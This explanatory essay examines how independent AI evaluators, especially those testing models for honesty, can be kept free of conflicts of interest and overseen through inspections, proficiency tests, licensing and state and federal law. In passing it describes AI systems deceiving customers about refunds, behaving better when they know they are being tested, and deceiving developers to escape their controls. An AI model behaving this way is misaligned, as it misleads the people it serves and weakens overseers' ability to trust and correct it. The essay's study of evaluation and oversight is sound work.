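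Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, which creates openings for others. Trout joined AIUC after finishing the research. In November, the insurer Cowbell introduced a separate policy for smaller businesses that covers incidents outside their standard policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). As exclusions spread, more businesses may need a test result to get cover, and evaluators could earn more from customers who want accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance needs clear liability laws, because an insurer has little to fear from harm if no court would hold its client responsible.

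For now, AIUC-1 is more useful as evidence about security and reliability than about honesty in general. Zeltser warns that some controls in its safety and society sections rely on judgment and that a company may satisfy them with documents alone. A buyer should ask which of those controls AIUC tested.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley restricts

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, which limits what else an audit firm can do for its client. A firm may not keep a company's books while auditing them, for example, because it would be checking its own work. The SEC's rules also require the audit committee of the company's board to approve the auditor's services in advance, and the partners most involved in an audit to rotate off it after five or seven years.

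A similar ban would affect several AI evaluators. A company that sells a developer training data and then ranks its models is partly grading its own product. Kalkar and colleagues would bar licensed evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. AIUC currently combines these jobs under its AIUC-1 standard. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, writes that AIUC's team finds the gaps in a client's safeguards, helps fix them and then runs the tests. Sigman works for Schellman, one of the standard's auditors, and presents this as a convenience. The arrangement probably makes agents safer, but a failed test would also reflect badly on AIUC's advice.

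Evaluators can still be helpful under the ban. An evaluator should explain what problems it found and what evidence would show that the developer had fixed them, but leave the repairs to the developer or another firm.

Sarbanes-Oxley lets an audit firm sell consulting to companies it doesn't audit. AI evaluation needs a broader rule, because an evaluator can profit from the success of a competitor of the company it evaluates. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded evaluators. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still has its stake, a harsh report on OpenAI could benefit one of Goodfire's owners. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't prohibit the arrangement. It isn't clear from the public announcements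 whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

American heart specialists have a sensible rule that a doctor with ties to the maker of a competing drug can discuss a treatment guideline but can't vote on the relevant recommendations. An AI evaluator with a developer among its shareholders could likewise share its technical findings on a competitor's model and leave the verdict to someone else. A developer should not own any part of an organization that gives the verdict on that developer's models.

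### Fees, former employers and a cap on income

Most proposals ban fees that depend on the verdict, and such a ban is easy to defend. It should also cover bonuses for finding faults, which would reward an evaluator for counting borderline answers as lies. A payment for accuracy, like the one in Gujarat, is different because an evaluator can earn it whether the result is good or bad for the client. AI evaluators could earn such a bonus when a repeat test confirms their work, at least on questions with clear answers.

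Rules on employment should cover past jobs as well as current ones. Bak-Coleman notes that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard covers employment by the developer during the evaluation, whereas the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Disclosing four years of past jobs would take an evaluator almost no effort. Banning everyone who had worked for a developer in that time would make qualified evaluators much harder to find, because the developers have trained many of the people who know how to test their models.

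A cap on income from one client limits how much an evaluator can lose by offending that client. If no client may provide more than 10% of an evaluator's income, losing one is painful but survivable. However, an evaluator that worked for six leading developers would then need to get at least 40% of its income from other sources. A new firm's first client provides all of its income, so the cap should take effect gradually. It should count credits, data sales and sponsorship as well as fees.

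A cap would not catch a conflict like Accenture's joint sales of Claude, which calls for a rule against other significant business.

### Should evaluators rotate?

Sarbanes-Oxley requires audit partners to rotate but lets the audit firm stay. In Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), Hatfield, an accounting researcher, argues that replacing the whole firm would add little. A new partner needs two to three years to get up to speed, and a new firm might need another year. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor, replies in the same article that changing partners ends the personal relationship but leaves the institutional one.

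Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months, so an evaluator that needed two to three years to learn a developer's systems would still be learning during the first 12 to 18 releases. AI evaluators can probably learn faster, especially when they use similar tests on every model, but an embedded team also has to understand the developer's training systems, records and staff. A reasonable compromise would be to replace the lead evaluator every few years, with the old and new leads overlapping for a time, and occasionally have a different organization repeat the work.

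Rotating evaluators is more useful when an administrator assigns them, because rotation alone still lets the company being evaluated choose the next one. Gujarat's old system required rotation, but a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another.

### When a developer buys the evaluator

An evaluator's ownership can change after it has earned the public's trust. When OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, users could at least keep copies of its open-source software. Buying a company that holds secret test questions or customers' unreleased models would do more damage, because the new owner might see material that its competitors had given to a neutral party.

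An evaluator's contracts should set out what happens if an AI developer tries to buy it, before anyone makes an offer. The evaluator should lose its third-party status for that developer's models once serious talks begin, because its founders already have a reason to please the buyer. The developer's competitors should be able to recover their data and end their contracts. A university or other custodian could hold the private questions, and any result published during the talks should carry a warning.

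These terms would make some evaluators less valuable to acquirers, which investors won't like. A testing company that wants to keep the option of being acquired by a developer could still offer useful software, but it shouldn't expect the public to treat its verdicts on that developer as independent.

### Would stricter rules leave anyone to do the work?

Assignment only helps if there are several good evaluators to choose from. If three organizations can test a model for deception and two have ties to its developer, the administrator has only one independent option. The field is small, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and developers' employees share social networks and similar ideas about AI risk. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and new entrants, but that will take time. Until then, an administrator may have to accept some experts with conflicts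 of interest for technical work and give the final decision to people without those conflicts.

Developers may also object that an administrator will choose evaluators badly because it doesn't understand the technology. Developers often do know which test fits a model best. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies advise on a job's technical requirements but not vote on who gets it. An administrator that compared written test plans might choose better than a developer that wanted a well-known evaluator's name on its safety report.

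Capture is a more serious risk. If all evaluators depend on one administrator, whoever controls it can influence all of them. Developers could lobby for weak leadership, and a government could replace officials who approved embarrassing tests. Evaluators might also avoid criticizing the fund's methods because they depend on its money. Fixed terms, published assignments and outside audits would help, as would allowing evaluators with other sources of money to operate. A pooled fund could pay for the required tests while donors supported work the administrator had overlooked.

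### Donors with their own ties

Philanthropy lets an evaluator operate without developers' fees but can leave it dependent on one foundation. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026 that total about $26 million, including $22.7 million in October. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also supported METR's parent organization and recommended a grant of about $2.2 million to Apollo Research, according to its *Apollo Research General Support*. If it stopped funding AI evaluation, several organizations would have to look for money at the same time.

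Donors may have financial interests in the result as well. Bak-Coleman notes that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. A donor who owns shares in a developer gains when its models look safe. If that donor also fears AI, it is hard to predict how their funding would bias the evaluation. Evaluators should ask large donors about such investments and publish the answers.

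METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as the donations made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from all employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce still accepts them and publishes what share of its funding they make up. Its policy also allows developers to pay for evaluations, though it had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026. Both organizations are nonprofits, so readers have to check their policies to see these differences.

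### Does legal form matter?

A nonprofit evaluator has the advantage of having no shareholders who expect profits and no shares that a developer could buy. But it still has to pay salaries, and it may need developers' permission to test unreleased models. An executive who wants a nonprofit to grow can worry as much about losing a large donor as a founder does about losing a client.

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. It made the change because it expected more demand for its work than a nonprofit could meet. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell monitoring tools for AI agents. Apollo plans to keep evaluating frontier developers and to sell its tools first to companies that lead in building or using agents, so the same developer could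 be a client for both. A ban modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley would make Apollo choose, for each developer, between evaluating it and selling it tools.

Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the company's mission first. It will reserve a second when the board grows to six. Mission directors hold a third of the seats either way, so the other directors can outvote them unless they have a veto, which Apollo's announcement doesn't mention. Apollo and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but few people would consider Anthropic's tests of its own models independent on that basis.

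Nonprofit status may not last either. Apollo's new company had an outside firm value the intellectual property it wanted from the old nonprofit project, then bought it at that price. Donors who want their money to support independent testing permanently could require a nonprofit evaluator to get their consent before selling its tests to a business.

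## Who should check the evaluators?

An evaluator can refuse developers' money, have no shares to sell, and still do poor work. It may write easy questions, misread evasive answers or drop a run it should have kept, and readers of the finished report usually can't tell. Accountants, forensic laboratories and testing firms all have overseers who check their work. Most of these overseers' methods would also work on an honesty test, though none would catch every fault.

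### Five ways to check an honesty test

Fairwater, the invented evaluator in the sample disclosure statement, found that Orrin-4 lied in 60 of 2,000 conversations. An overseer could start before any testing, by deciding whether to accredit Fairwater. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, methods and records, and approves it for particular kinds of test. Kalkar and colleagues recommend limiting approval in this way, so that an evaluator approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms wouldn't be approved to assess a company's cyber capabilities. Accreditation would show that Fairwater had sensible procedures for registering its plans and keeping transcripts, but not that it followed them when it tested Orrin-4. Kalkar and colleagues find that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet.

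A proficiency test gives the evaluator a sample whose correct answer the organizer already knows. Forensic laboratories test their analysts this way. For an honesty test, the organizer could train a model to misstate the refund policy whenever a customer mentions a gift card, then send it to several evaluators along with an unaltered copy. A good evaluator should find the planted lie only in the altered model. The unaltered copy is needed because an evaluator that called everything a lie would otherwise get a perfect score.

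Suppose the altered model lies in 4% of its conversations with an evaluator. In 500 conversations, it would lie in about 20 on average, and in fewer than 11 only about 1% of the time. An evaluator that reports only five lies is probably missing some.

Evaluators, like AI models, may behave better when they know somebody is testing them. Kalkar and colleagues therefore suggest mixing proficiency tests into routine work where possible, so that evaluators don't know which cases are simulated. This would be difficult in AI because there are few leading developers and their models are easy to recognize. An administrator that assigned evaluators could hide the tests by sending out a doctored copy of a real model, with the developer's consent.

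Passing a proficiency test shows that an evaluator can apply a method, but the method may be wrong. For example, an evaluator could grade factual accuracy perfectly and learn nothing about honesty. Forensic scientists deal with this through separate reviews of the evidence for each method, and Kalkar and colleagues want research institutions to do the same for AI evaluation.

The cheapest check would be to regrade Fairwater's 2,000 stored transcripts. Because both graders would read the same conversations, random variation in the model's answers couldn't explain a difference between their results. If the second grader counted 95 lies and Fairwater had reported a different number, either the two graders define a lie differently or one of them was careless. Running the same scenarios again could expose invented results. Writing new scenarios would cost the most, but only this check would show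 whether Fairwater's scenarios were too easy.

Random back-checks worked well in Gujarat, but they are less likely to catch an evaluator that does only a few jobs. If an evaluator writes 100 reports and ten are too lenient, random checks on 20 have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. If it writes ten reports and one is too lenient, random checks on two have only a 20% chance of including it. An overseer of small AI evaluators would have to check a much larger share of their work.

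The PCAOB, the American board that oversees public companies' auditors, inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors read the files behind audit reports. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which inspectors would examine some evaluations chosen at random, some with especially serious consequences, and some that had drawn credible complaints. The inspectors could accept the work, require specific corrections or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or testing at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would bar it from new assignments.

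Fairwater's inspectors could start with the run it abandoned, which had a 4.3% lie rate, higher than the 3.0% it reported. Fairwater said it abandoned the run because a software fault was cutting answers short. The inspectors could check the transcripts to see whether this happened, and read the drafts to see what Orrin asked Fairwater to change.

The PCAOB normally gives an audit firm a year to fix weaknesses in its quality controls before making them public. A leading AI developer may release about six models in that time, so inspectors of AI evaluators would need to set a shorter deadline.

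Finally, someone could challenge a published result, as rivals can at the TPC. Under the procedure Kalkar and colleagues propose, the company being evaluated could dispute a finding before a panel of evaluators not involved in the original work. Unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record. Outsiders could complain, and a credible complaint might lead to an inspection. For honesty tests, outsiders probably need a formal right to challenge a result, because a developer has no reason to dispute one that is too lenient. A competitor could run the public version of Orrin-4 under the published settings and submit transcripts of lies that Fairwater's scenarios had missed. Requiring reproducible transcripts, and perhaps a refundable deposit, would discourage frivolous challenges.

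### Could MLCommons do it?

Competitors could also check evaluations together, through a consortium. MLCommons, whose members include universities as well as companies, grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI systems that began in 2018. Companies that submit MLPerf results can inspect one another's code and logs and raise objections before the results are published. This review improves on the TPC's early practice, which let vendors advertise a result before anyone had reviewed it. MLPerf's rules also forbid software that detects the benchmark, and MLCommons may audit a randomly chosen submission in the tests of how fast systems run trained models.

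AILuminate, the safety benchmark that MLCommons launched in December 2024, is harder for competitors to check than MLPerf because the prompts used in official tests are hidden. It began with 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and unsafe specialist advice. MLCommons published half for practice and kept the other half for official tests. A group of AI models judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and the system being tested gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

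The grades can also sound better than they are. A system was "Good" if it gave 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unacceptable answers as a reference built from openly available models. If the reference failed on 4% of prompts, a system that failed on 5.9% would still be "Good" after giving about 700 unacceptable answers to 12,000 hidden prompts. "Excellent" required fewer than 0.1% unacceptable answers.

Staff from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel worked on AILuminate alongside academics and representatives of civil society. Developers bring useful expertise, and each has a reason to object if a rule favors a competitor. But all of them benefit if a "Good" rating is easy to get, just as every computer maker benefited from inflated TPC-A scores. A consortium like MLCommons would therefore be better at checking whether evaluators followed a procedure than at deciding how often a model may lie and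 still pass. The question of how much lying to allow hasn't come up directly in AILuminate, since none of its original categories covers lying to users in general. The closest are defamation and unsafe advice.

### How much assurance can an audit give?

An overseer also has to tell readers how far they can rely on a report it has approved. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to accept from the company without verifying it. The table applies these levels to a developer's claim that its model is honest.

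| Level | The auditor's position | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | How often the supplied version lied in the cases tested | Whether the company withheld worse results |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Whether internal tests and staff interviews support the public claim | Whether the company had falsified its records |
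| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems and practices | Whether the claim holds for internal use as well as public products | Whether the company had carried out a careful deception |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | That the company had not faked or hidden important evidence | Whether the definition of a lie was a good one |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organizationally feasible. Even an AAL-2 audit would therefore have to assume that the developer wasn't carefully deceiving the auditor.

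The levels describe how much an auditor can trust the company's evidence, so a bad honesty test would still be bad at AAL-4. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks as a model changes. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

They also want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They ask AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' work. Letting a developer choose who assesses its auditor would recreate the client-pays problem one level up, so this money should probably go through a pooled fund too. Several of the people who wrote these proposals work for evaluators and testing businesses,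 including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain work if audits became standard.

### What the laws require

Illinois is the only American state that requires AI developers to undergo an independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the requirement applies to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires auditors to have technical expertise in AI safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The audit report must name the people who conducted the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

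The Illinois law doesn't create a body to license auditors or inspect their work. The penalties that Levi and colleagues describe, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply to developers. The developer chooses the auditor, and can restrict its note-taking and stop it from copying or keeping documents. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could leave a future inspector with few records to review. The state normally receives the same redacted report as the public.

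The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own published safety framework. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover but leaves most of the standards to the developer, so a company could follow a weak framework and still pass the audit.

California has done more to regulate evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO on grounds such as conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO may take payment from the company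 it assesses at "reasonable market rates" if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

A developer might volunteer for an audit because it could help in court. SB 813 makes an audit under one of the state's identified standards relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A lenient audit could therefore be worth money to a developer even if no customer ever read it.

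A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, and members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while taking part in its audit. The legislature dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have barred them from working for the company for 12 months before or after the audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it would usually not cover a voluntary honesty test, so an unregistered evaluator could still sell one.

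Connecticut started a pilot in May 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against standards it sets. Taking part is voluntary, but companies whose systems pass can get some support for their defense in civil cases. Even with so few evaluators, the pilot could produce useful evidence if the state had some of them test the same system and compared the results.

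The most demanding proposal is *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. It would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, not just whether the developer had followed its own rules.

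The bill would also require the department to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO could therefore lose its license over a lenient report, but the developer would still choose and hire it. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry.

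The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as introduced on July 23 and pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced. If the FRONTIER Act passed in its current form, it would override state laws on auditing frontier developers for catastrophic risk. Its sponsors name the Illinois law as a target.

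The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. A developer may skip this step if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic in a field this small, but it also gives developers a reason to set demanding qualifications and then report that nobody met them. Signing is voluntary, although the code helps companies show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

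| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must developers take part? | Who approves evaluators? | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Yes, if large | Nobody | Catastrophic |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 2028 | No | Government Operations Agency | Any risk from an AI system |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registry due by 2029 | No | The same agency registers them | Compliance with state law |
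| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted | No | Department of Consumer Protection | Set by the state |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced | Yes, if large | Commerce Department, for IVOs | Catastrophic |
| EU code of practice | Published in 2025 | Only those that sign | Nobody in advance | Systemic |

### Should evaluators need a license?

A license would help buyers and regulators tell competent evaluators from firms that merely advertise AI testing. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), argued that there are "no reliable standards" for who is qualified to test advanced AI. An overseer could also punish an evaluator by revoking its license, which would be harder to ignore than a small fine.

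At a hearing covered by Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition testified for AB 1405 and compared registered AI auditors to the accountants who audit companies' financial statements. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", arguing that without objective standards for judging auditors, a registry would encourage questionable audits and breed distrust. In an earlier letter opposing the bill, the Chamber and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent".

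These groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, so they benefit from delay. Their argument is also partly circular, because evaluators need audits to practice on before anyone can write good standards. But Bennett has a point about the registry. According to the digest of AB 1405, auditors register by paying a fee and providing required information, and they must then display their registration number in advertisements. A customer could easily mistake the number for proof of skill.

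Licensing could also lock in a bad method. Suppose a rule had required evaluators to use accuracy tests to measure honesty, a practice that Ren and colleagues criticized. The rule would have rewarded knowledgeable models whether or not they were honest, and an evaluator with a better test might have had trouble getting a license.

The cost of a license favors established firms. Suppose the paperwork and security checks cost $200,000 a year. An evaluator with 40 clients could cover this by adding $5,000 to each bill, while one with two clients would have to add $100,000. Kalkar and colleagues propose adjusting the requirements to an evaluator's size and letting specialists work under a larger organization that remains responsible for the result. That would help small firms survive, but a new evaluator might then depend on an established competitor for work.

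Whoever licenses evaluators could also abuse that power. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would license IVOs and could revoke their licenses. An administration that wanted good news about American AI might find technical reasons to revoke a strict evaluator's license. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the overseer may need protection from political changes and that it could be a nonprofit, like the body that accredits American engineering degrees. A nonprofit would be less exposed to elections, though developers could still try to influence its board.

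A license can regulate conduct without prescribing a particular test. An overseer can already check whether an evaluator keeps complete records, discloses conflicts and understands basic statistics. Kalkar and colleagues recommend starting with what an overseer can verify now and requiring specific methods only after researchers have validated them. Under the FRONTIER Act, each applicant would instead propose its own methods and explain how it would keep them current, and it could lose its license if they became obsolete. This would avoid writing one test into law, but it would give officials a lot of discretion over methods that experts still dispute.

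Developers have also objected to strict oversight. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry resistance to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. In June 2026, Anthropic asked governments to explore licensing evaluators, but The Next Web reported in October that a bill the company was circulating in Congress would not require evaluators to have a license.

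### Ordinary dishonesty

The mandatory American rules would do little to uncover a chatbot that regularly misleads its customers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on the most severe harms. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. The model must also have helped create a weapon, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

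Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 10 million customers that they can't have a refund, and each loses $50. The total loss is $500 million, half the Illinois threshold. If each lost $150, the total would be $1.5 billion, which exceeds the threshold, but the losses would come from millions of separate conversations, so a developer could argue that there was no single incident.

The Illinois law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It creates no such duty when a model deceives a customer about a refund. The EU code comes somewhat closer to covering such cases because it lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but it focuses on large-scale effects on society.

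Starting with catastrophes makes sense because nobody can undo the release of a virus, while a company can refund its customers. There are also too few evaluators to test everything, and studying customer service would take some of them away from work on weapons or loss of control. Existing law offers some protection against ordinary deception, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws.

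But customers can only complain about lies they notice, and independent tests could find the ones they miss. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a focus on catastrophic risk lets developers' priorities determine what evaluators look for, at the expense of more common harms. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organizations used AI in at least one business function. Those organizations need to know how a model behaves in their own work, because a finding about one use may not apply to another. For example, a model that answers refund questions honestly for an airline may still mislead patients about a hospital's prices.

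Kalkar and colleagues would require an independent evaluation only when the potential harm is serious or hard to reverse, when the people affected are vulnerable, or when existing regulators can't assess the system themselves. That might include a hospital's chatbot but probably not a tool that drafts routine emails.

California's new framework and Connecticut's pilot are broad enough to include honesty tests of this kind. But both are voluntary, so a developer that expects its model to fail can decline to take part.
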